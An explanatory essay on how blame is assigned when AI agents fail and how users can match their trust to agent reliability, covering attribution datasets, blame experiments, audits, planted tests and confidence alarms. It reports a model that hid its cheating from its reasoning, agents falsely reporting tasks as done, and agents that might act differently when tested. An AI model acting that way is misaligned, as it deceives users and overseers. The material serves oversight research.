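Rewarding steps for how they look can also make them less informative. Prat's expert ignores useful information when rewarded this way. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intentions by no longer mentioning them.

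Malenfant instead tried rewarding a step for the difference it makes. His method sets up pairs of games that look the same but contain different dangers, then replays each game with and without the lookup. Models optimised this way kept looking up the danger, and their behaviour held up when the pattern changed. To use this method, the researcher must be able to replay the environment and must know its hidden facts. A user who has asked an agent to rebook a real flight cannot replay the task and does not know the hidden facts.

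## When a task fails, what gets the blame?

A user who can't replay a task still has to decide what went wrong with it. The traveller wanted a fare that would give money back and got one that gives only travel credit. This single failure has at least three possible causes:

- **The agent.** It read the fare page, which mentions the credit, and could have asked the traveller or picked another fare.
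- **The instructions.** The traveller asked for a "refundable" fare and never said that this meant money back.
- **The environment.** The airline's website labels credit-only fares as refundable.

If a refundable fare under $400 was available, a question from the agent, a clearer request from the traveller, or a better label from the airline would each probably have led to the right ticket. So asking what would have changed the result doesn't single out one culprit.

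### Finding the decisive error

Researchers who study failed runs often look for the cause only in what the agents did. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they count the earliest. In the travel credit example, the decisive error is the agent's choice of fare. The definition excludes the traveller's wording and the airline's label because neither is a step an agent took.

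Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs, in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and each of those runs has at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator that directs the work and a "web surfer" that uses the browser. Some of the Magentic-One runs have over 100 steps.

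Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They worked from the logs, so each label is a judgment about what would have happened if the step had been right.

Under this definition, correcting the mistaken step also allows all the later steps to change and be correct. Taken literally, it can therefore pick out a mistake that the agent already fixed. Suppose an agent opens the wrong booking, notices, goes back, and then picks the wrong fare. It would have succeeded if it had opened the right booking and done everything correctly from there, so the definition picks out the wrong booking instead of the wrong fare.

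Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the responsible agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with newer models. The table includes both sets of results. For GPT-4o, it averages the results of tests in which the model had the right answer to the research question and tests in which it didn't.

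| | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

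When given the whole log, GPT-4o was worse than chance at finding the step that caused the failure in short runs. The newer models are much better, but even the best of them found the right step in only 39% of Magentic-One's runs. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short runs and 28 from Magentic-One, so the true rate behind that 39% could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Methods designed for this job may do better than simply asking a model.

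A rough answer may be enough for a developer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, GPT-4o's score on Magentic-One's runs rose from 4% to 43%. GPT-4o also correctly identified the web surfer as the agent responsible for the most failures, whichever way it read the logs. A developer with many failed runs could use this to decide which agent to improve first. It is less useful to the traveller, who has one failed booking, because a tendency across many runs is weak evidence about what caused a particular failure.

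### What a score for finding errors measures

A model can score well without understanding the failure if the labelled steps tend to fall in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of retail tasks where always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. Many of these agents failed by leaving something out, and the labels mark the point where they gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to a model acting as judge, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, still below the score for always naming the last step. The judge's earlier mistakes therefore came partly from applying a different standard for which step was decisive.

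The same problem may affect a more surprising result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small language models as the models read failed runs. With one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the labelled step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold information about the failure that they don't express. But a classifier trained on labelled runs could also have learned where in a run the labelled step usually comes.

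More complete records seem to help in identifying what caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collected 220 failed runs with full traces, and Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that such traces can make attribution substantially more accurate. A user who sees only the agent's closing message has very little of this record.

### Evidence that the agents didn't use

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically came 18% of the way through. Because 88 of those runs came from Who&When, they could compare their results with the experts' labels. The origin they identified was the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step only acted on it. When it was later, the labelled step was in most cases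 a real mistake that the agents had repaired, which is the odd case that the definition allows.

In 34 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. Correcting only one fault might not have made these runs succeed, so looking for a single cause could be a mistake.

Many of the failures seem avoidable. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Of these, the agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

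The flight agent's false statement about the refund fits this pattern. The airline's website caused the first problem by logging the agent out. But the agent then saw an error page, and could have tried again or told the traveller that the refund claim had failed. An agent isn't excused by a problem in its environment if it had the evidence to notice that problem.

Agents that act on contrary evidence may go on to succeed, so the 88% doesn't mean that agents usually ignore it. Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues didn't have a human repeat it. The evidence may also look clearer to a reader who knows the run failed than it did at the time.

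Noticing a problem often wasn't enough to fix it either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some kind of response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, so the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way.

### An answer that no agent gave

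Wang and colleagues found one cause of failure by accident. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and stopped the whole system. In 25 of those runs, the software running the experiment then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A simple text search of the logs detects the crash, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

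The experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 runs, mostly the web surfer. They could be right, since the web surfer may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But nobody can know whether the team would have recovered from it, and the experts had no label for a failure of the surrounding software. A model that learns to match their labels will blame the web surfer for some runs that a content filter ended.

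*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids this problem in its later dataset by removing runs that failed because of infrastructure errors before labelling the rest. The paper's reason is that the cause of these failures was trivial to identify. Removing them makes the labels cleaner, but the dataset then can't be used to test whether a model recognises when no agent was at fault, which a user often needs to know.

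### Blaming the person who delegated

People also blame whoever gave the machine the job. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office said "companies can't hide behind algorithms". An early version of *Hiding Behind Machines* opens with this story, and its experiment tests whether people can avoid blame by giving a task to a machine.

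In the experiment, 149 people solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count for another participant. That participant earned money if one randomly chosen answer was right. For about half the group the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participants who depended on the answers could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for every possible case before they knew what had happened.

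| Possible delegate | Answer | Average change in pay if the chooser did the work | If the chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Right | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Person | Wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | Right | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Algorithm | Wrong | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 44 cents more than people who had done the work themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. *Hiding Behind Machines* concludes that people may be able to avoid punishment by delegating to machines, though on average people received a small reward even when the answer was wrong.

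The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the two groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of whether they do. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more when the answer was right, so participants may have liked delegating to it a little better, whatever the result. The result mattered about three times as much as who had done the work, as research on outcome bias would predict.

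The choosers didn't seem to expect any protection. 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They delegated more when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a sensible reason to delegate.

### Blaming the machine

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people to judge "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In others, rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

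What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this an *inverse outcome effect*, the opposite of ordinary outcome bias.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that people who see serious harm look for a human who is really responsible, and don't want a robot to take the blame in that person's place. Or people may use blame to change behaviour, and after real harm they would rather change a human's behaviour than a robot's. Blame may also serve to make an example of someone, but making an example of a robot doesn't influence other machines.

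The effect needs more evidence before anyone relies on these explanations. About 43 people read each version of the story, and the effect was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it was unaware (p = 0.078). The statistical evidence is much stronger for the broader finding that outcomes affect blame differently for robots, people and companies, but that finding also comes from a single story.

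*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found no such leniency towards machines. In two experiments with 200 people each, participants judged bail decisions based on real cases. They blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree, both as advisers and as decision makers. However, they were more likely to say that humans had a duty to protect the defendant's rights than that AI systems did. People can apparently blame a machine for a failure without thinking that the duty was the machine's.

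### User, AI or developer?

A user and an AI agent both contribute to what happens when the agent carries out a task. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking into bank accounts. In one experiment, they varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

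| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Blame depended mostly on who chose the method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. The second row is closest to ordinary use of an agent, where the user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. In that case, the user still got a blame rating of 50 for asking an AI to make money.

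Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The person got a rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

Adding other parties to the story also changed the ratings. In one version, the AI's developer had skipped the security tests. Participants held the user less responsible, even though the user in this version had left the AI unsupervised. Their view of the AI hardly changed. Another version described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. A company could therefore shift blame away from its customers, or towards them, by changing how it describes its product.

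These results conflict on whether people blame machines less than humans. Stuart and Kneer found that they do, Lima and colleagues found little difference, and Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human. Some of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. In Carro and Lagnado's main story, the AI gets more blame than the user, but the AI broke the law and the user didn't. When a person and an AI make the same decision, Carro and Lagnado, like Stuart and Kneer, found that the AI gets less blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* instead examines blame for the person who handed over the work.

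Most of this evidence comes from people who read short stories and had nothing at stake. *Hiding Behind Machines* used real money, but its task was a set of puzzles. The stories also told readers who did what. A traveller with the wrong ticket has at most the agent's own message to explain what happened, and a message such as "the airline's website caused a problem" already suggests that the website is to blame.

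### How blame affects trust

None of these experiments measured whether people trusted the agent less afterwards. But blame should affect trust, because a failure is evidence about an agent only to the extent that the agent caused it.

In the earlier example of good and poor agents, a failure on the first task raised the chance that the traveller's agent was poor from 10% to 77%, assuming the agent was at fault. If the airline's website would have stopped any agent, the chance should stay at 10%. If the website and the agent are equally likely to be the cause, it should rise to about 43%. So two people who see the same failure can reasonably trust the agent to very different degrees if they blame different causes.

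People can blame the wrong thing when a task fails. Suppose an agent gets 30% of refund claims wrong because it mistakes error pages for receipts. A traveller who blames the airline's website each time will keep trusting the agent, no matter how many claims fail.

Blaming the instructions can be just as misleading. Say the traveller thinks there is a 50% chance that unclear wording caused a failed claim, rewrites the request, and sees the next claim go through. That success is only weak evidence that the wording was at fault, because an agent that fails 30% of the time would succeed 70% of the time with the old wording too. Even if clear wording would have made the agent 99% reliable, one success should raise the traveller's belief in that explanation only from 50% to 59%.

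When the traveller is deciding whether to use the product again, it matters little whether the model made a mistake or the software around it crashed, since the refund is missing either way. The cause matters a lot when choosing a fix, because switching to a better model won't stop the crashes, and rewriting the instructions won't teach the agent to recognise an error page.

When the instructions were unclear, the traveller has some reason to keep trusting the agent. It followed the instructions as written, and next time the traveller can specify that "refundable" means money back. But that clears up only one word, and an agent that guessed what "refundable" meant will probably guess at other unclear words too. The traveller won't always know in advance which ones to explain.

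## What can bring trust into line with an agent's reliability?

A user who works out why one task failed still has to decide how much to trust the agent with the next one. They can easily misjudge this because they never see many of the agent's failures. Possible remedies include random inspections and software that estimates whether a run has failed. Comparing them requires a definition of well-placed trust.

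### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the traveller rates each finished task from 0% to 100% for how sure they are that the agent did it properly. The ratings are calibrated for a kind of task if the agent did 80% of the tasks rated 80% properly, 60% of those rated 60%, and so on. For any rating *c*:

P(task done properly given a rating of c) = c

Ratings *discriminate* if successes tend to get higher ratings than failures. The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

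Trust can be calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures, or the reverse. If the agent files 80% of refund claims properly, a traveller who gives every claim an 80% chance of having been filed properly is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which claims to check. A traveller who gives every success a 60% chance and every failure a 50% chance discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about the failures.

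A user's trust can also match everything they see and still be wrong. In Advani's customer-service data, a user who believed the agents' messages would see these success rates:

| Business | Tasks that seem done | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88% | 78% |
| Online shop | 88% | 78% |
| Telecom | 89% | 89% |

Assuming the agents reported every real success as done, the user would overrate the airline and shop agents by ten points and think all three services equally reliable. The user would be about right only in telecom, where the customer could check the work independently. More experience would only make the user more confident in the 88% figure.

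A remedy should change how people act on an agent's advice as well as how much they say they trust it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people decided which university students needed extra support, with advice from a simulated AI system. The correlation between people's stated trust and how often they agreed with the advice was only 0.25, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

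### How confident are people when they miss an error?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had missed it, so it was little guide to whether they had fixed the error.

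People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, at 4.14 when they caught an error and 3.49 when they missed one. But a rating was useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call any amount of checking thorough.

After the first round, participants saw how their code had really performed. They fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Finding out what they had missed may have made them check better, but everyone saw the results, so practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence was no better calibrated than before.

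### Random audits

A firm can get similar feedback on real work by inspecting a random sample of finished tasks in depth. If 5% of tasks contain an error and the inspector never misses one, the chance of finding at least one error in 45 tasks is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. In general:

tasks to inspect = ln(1 − chance of finding an error) / ln(1 − error rate)

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people understand research that AI has automated. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 25%. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits would have only a 58% chance.

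Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If 2 of the 45 tasks contain errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 15%. An audit this size is still large enough to reveal a gap like the airline's, where about 11% of the agents' claims of success were false. The chance that 45 inspections would find none of those false claims is about 0.5%.

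The sample has to be random because errors may cluster in tasks that people don't usually check. Suppose an agent makes 900 date changes without a mistake and gets half of 100 refunds wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. A user who checks 45 date changes because they are easy to check will find no errors. Even a random sample of 45 tasks would include only about four or five refunds, so judging how far to trust the agent with refunds requires a separate random sample of them. Su adds that the agent shouldn't be able to predict which of its claims someone will check, since it could then work carefully only on those.

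The inspection also has to be independent of the agent's report. If the inspector relies on a report that conceals four out of five errors, 45 inspections have only a 36% chance of finding an error, and a 90% chance would require 230.

People who see an AI system's answer tend to adopt its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggested answers to difficult questions were more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This difference disappeared when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a reviewer who accepts the agent's framing tests "conformity to the agent" instead of whether the claim is true.

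An inspector should record a verdict before reading the agent's report, and the audit should count that verdict even if the inspector later changes their mind. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision, accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw the advice immediately.

At 15 minutes per inspection and $60 an hour, 45 inspections cost $675. That is more than $3 per task for an agent that does 200 tasks, but less than a cent for one that does 200,000. So audits make the most sense for large firms and for the companies that sell agents, which could publish the results for customers.

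It is unclear how much a published error rate would change customers' trust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves for future research the question of whether measured reliability would calibrate trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted an assistant less after seeing its errors, but seeing each error firsthand may have more effect than reading a percentage on a website.

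### Planted tasks with known answers

A firm can also give the agent tasks whose correct results the firm already knows, or plant bad results in the work its employees review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting bad results to test human reviewers. This measures the share of errors that reviewers notice, which an ordinary record can't show. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted errors (45%) and finds 4 real errors in 100 other tasks, the true error rate in those tasks is probably about 9%.

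This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were effectively planted, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the reviewer catches 45% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, the actual error rate in the example is 20%.

Tasks planted to test the agent have a similar problem. An agent may recognise a test and take more care, and a tester can't book and cancel real flights to check its work. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) addresses the choice of tests by using a limited number of them on situations that are common in real use but rare in the existing records.

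Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

### Confidence estimates from the whole run

It is easy to ask an agent how sure it is, but the answer reveals little. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software. Agents that made a single attempt claimed success 98% of the time, and the average confidence in silent failures was 93%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), two models averaged more than 84% confidence in the step where they made their first mistake.

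Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, doesn't rely on what the agent states. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability, and software can record the probability of every token the agent wrote. The method summarises these records in 48 numbers. They describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, what they look like at the start and end, and how long the run is. A simple formula turns the numbers into a confidence estimate:

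confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

The *x*s are the 48 numbers. The method learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from runs with known results. The best-scoring version sets many of the weights to zero.

The table compares that version with the agents' stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
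|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 12 points | 7 points | 66% | 75% |
| Graduate-level science | 45 points | 10 points | 59% | 71% |
| Very hard exam questions | 66 points | 3 points | 61% | 64% |

On the hardest questions, most of the improvement came from getting the overall level of confidence right, which doesn't help in deciding which results to check. The smaller gains in AUROC are more relevant to that decision.

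The method also needs labelled runs on tasks similar to the ones it will judge. When trained on multiple-choice questions, it was off by 50 points on the very hard exam questions, compared with 3 points when trained on the exam questions directly.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead estimates confidence by looking up past runs. On AppWorld, where failed runs often look clean, the method's AUROC averaged 86%, compared with 72% for the models' stated confidence. The method again requires knowing how earlier runs turned out, which a firm could learn from its random audits.

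These are improvements in a machine's score, but people may not use a better score well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people also saw a measure of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its argument or each word.

None of these displays reliably improved people's accuracy. Showing uncertainty about each word made people agree with the model more, and showing it for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. The researchers deliberately used the uncertainty estimates that models ordinarily produce, which are often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

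Other studies of advice also suggest that confidence scores have limited influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the confidence shown to people didn't strongly predict whether they switched answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI system whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed (higher when it was less accurate). Their own accuracy, calibration and discrimination all improved. But this learning presumably depends on finding out which answers were right, and users of agents often don't get that feedback.

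### Alarms with a limited false-alarm rate

A second model, called a verifier, can score the run after each step, and a low score could set off an alarm to warn the user before the agent finishes. But every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a successful run has a 5% chance of a low score at each of 20 independent steps, it will set off the alarm 64% of the time.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the false-alarm rate for the run as a whole. Their method updates one number after each step:

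M = probability of these scores in failed runs / probability of these scores in successful runs

Suppose the verifier gives low scores to 50% of steps in failed runs and 20% in successful ones, independently at each step. *M* starts at 1. Each low score multiplies it by 2.5 (0.5/0.2), and each high score multiplies it by about 0.63 (0.5/0.8). Three low scores in a row from the start bring it to about 15.6.

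If these probabilities are exactly right, *M* averages 1 across successful runs at every step. By Ville's inequality, *M* then reaches 10 in at most 10% of successful runs, no matter how long they last. More generally, an alarm set at 1/α has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the method estimates *M* from runs with known results. It then takes a separate group of successful runs, finds the highest value *M* reached in each, and uses those values to set the alarm. This step requires at least 49 successful runs for a 10% limit. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough for the whole method.

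On questions that require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. A simple cutoff on the verifier's scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. Suppose a user has 100 runs, of which 80 succeed. E-valuator would flag about 40 of them, including 25 successes, and the user would have to inspect all 40. About 93% of the other 60 would be successes, compared with 80% of all the runs, so the user could trust them more.

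The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it. A user who cares more about missed failures can reverse the test to limit those instead. Either way, the guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the labelled ones. Sadhuka and colleagues didn't test the alarm with users, and *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) cautions that predicting a failure accurately doesn't by itself make an intervention effective.

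More specific warnings did help people in *MUSE* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data. Users completed 90% of tasks successfully with the two versions that warned them about possible mistakes, and 50% with the version that didn't. A warning might point out that the agent had never inspected the missing data, which gives the user something definite to check. Users were also most confident with one of the versions that gave warnings, but average confidence can't show whether confidence rose more for correct results than for wrong ones.

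### Independent checks of the end state

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that worked through typed computer commands checked their own work 99.5% of the time. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but many wrong results still passed their checks. They repaired only about half of the wrong results they caught.

Asking more agents may not help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three agents whose agreement added no evidence because all three reports came from the same failed attempt. It recommends comparing the files before and after the task and running the tests on the actual files.

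For the traveller, an independent check could be a program that looks for the refund claim in the airline's records before the agent's message goes out. Wang and colleagues concluded that independent judges and fresh checks of the environment could address more of the failures they studied than other controls. But independence isn't enough if the judge uses the evidence poorly. Advani's model judges did badly even when they had the full conversation and the task specification.

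Checking the airline's records directly can bring the user's trust closer to the agent's reliability without teaching the user anything about trust. If the check reveals every failure, the user sees the agent's true success rate. But a check for a refund claim won't reveal that the new ticket is refundable only as travel credit unless somebody thought to include that.

A separate checker can also be wrong. The one in *Done Is Not Correct* held back three of the seven parts that were valid shapes but not what the user had asked for, and let the other four through. It also held back 11 correct parts, so a user who treated every part it held back as a failure would have trusted the agent too little.

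### Aiming the checks

People use agents to save time, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too much oversight reduces this benefit. It also warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can make people review less well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore suggests limiting each reviewer's workload. Automated rules would handle low-risk actions that the user can undo, and people would review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain.

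Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 5% wrong. An error costs $4,000 in 10 of the tasks and $50 in the other 90. A check costs $10 and catches 60% of errors, so by the earlier rule it is worth $120 on a costly task and $1.50 on a cheap one. Checking every task costs $1,000 and prevents an average of $1,335 in losses, for a net gain of $335. Checking only the costly tasks costs $100 and prevents an average of $1,200 in losses, for a net gain of $1,100.

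*PA-User* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with simulated users. Those with a limited budget for checking kept 94% of the benefit on high-stakes decisions with 49% of the checks. Real users may be worse at choosing what to check.

Software can help people choose which conversations to review. Reviewing the 5% that Advani's simple classifier rates most suspicious would find 51% of the false successes, compared with about 5% for a random sample of the same size. Reviewing the most suspicious 20% would find 89%. The classifier needs some labelled examples for each new business, but 50 to 100 of each kind brought its AUROC there to between 79% and 83%.

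Targeted checks find more errors than random checks but can't measure how common errors are. Half of the most suspicious 10% of conversations were false successes, compared with about 7% of all conversations. A firm that wants calibrated trust should therefore keep some random checks, which can also uncover expensive errors in tasks that nobody considered risky.

Checks on irreversible steps have to happen before the agent acts. An audit a week later could show that the flight agent had cancelled the old ticket too early, but it couldn't recover a lost seat. The traveller could approve only the cancellation and the purchase, have a program check the refund claim afterwards, and let the agent search for flights unsupervised.
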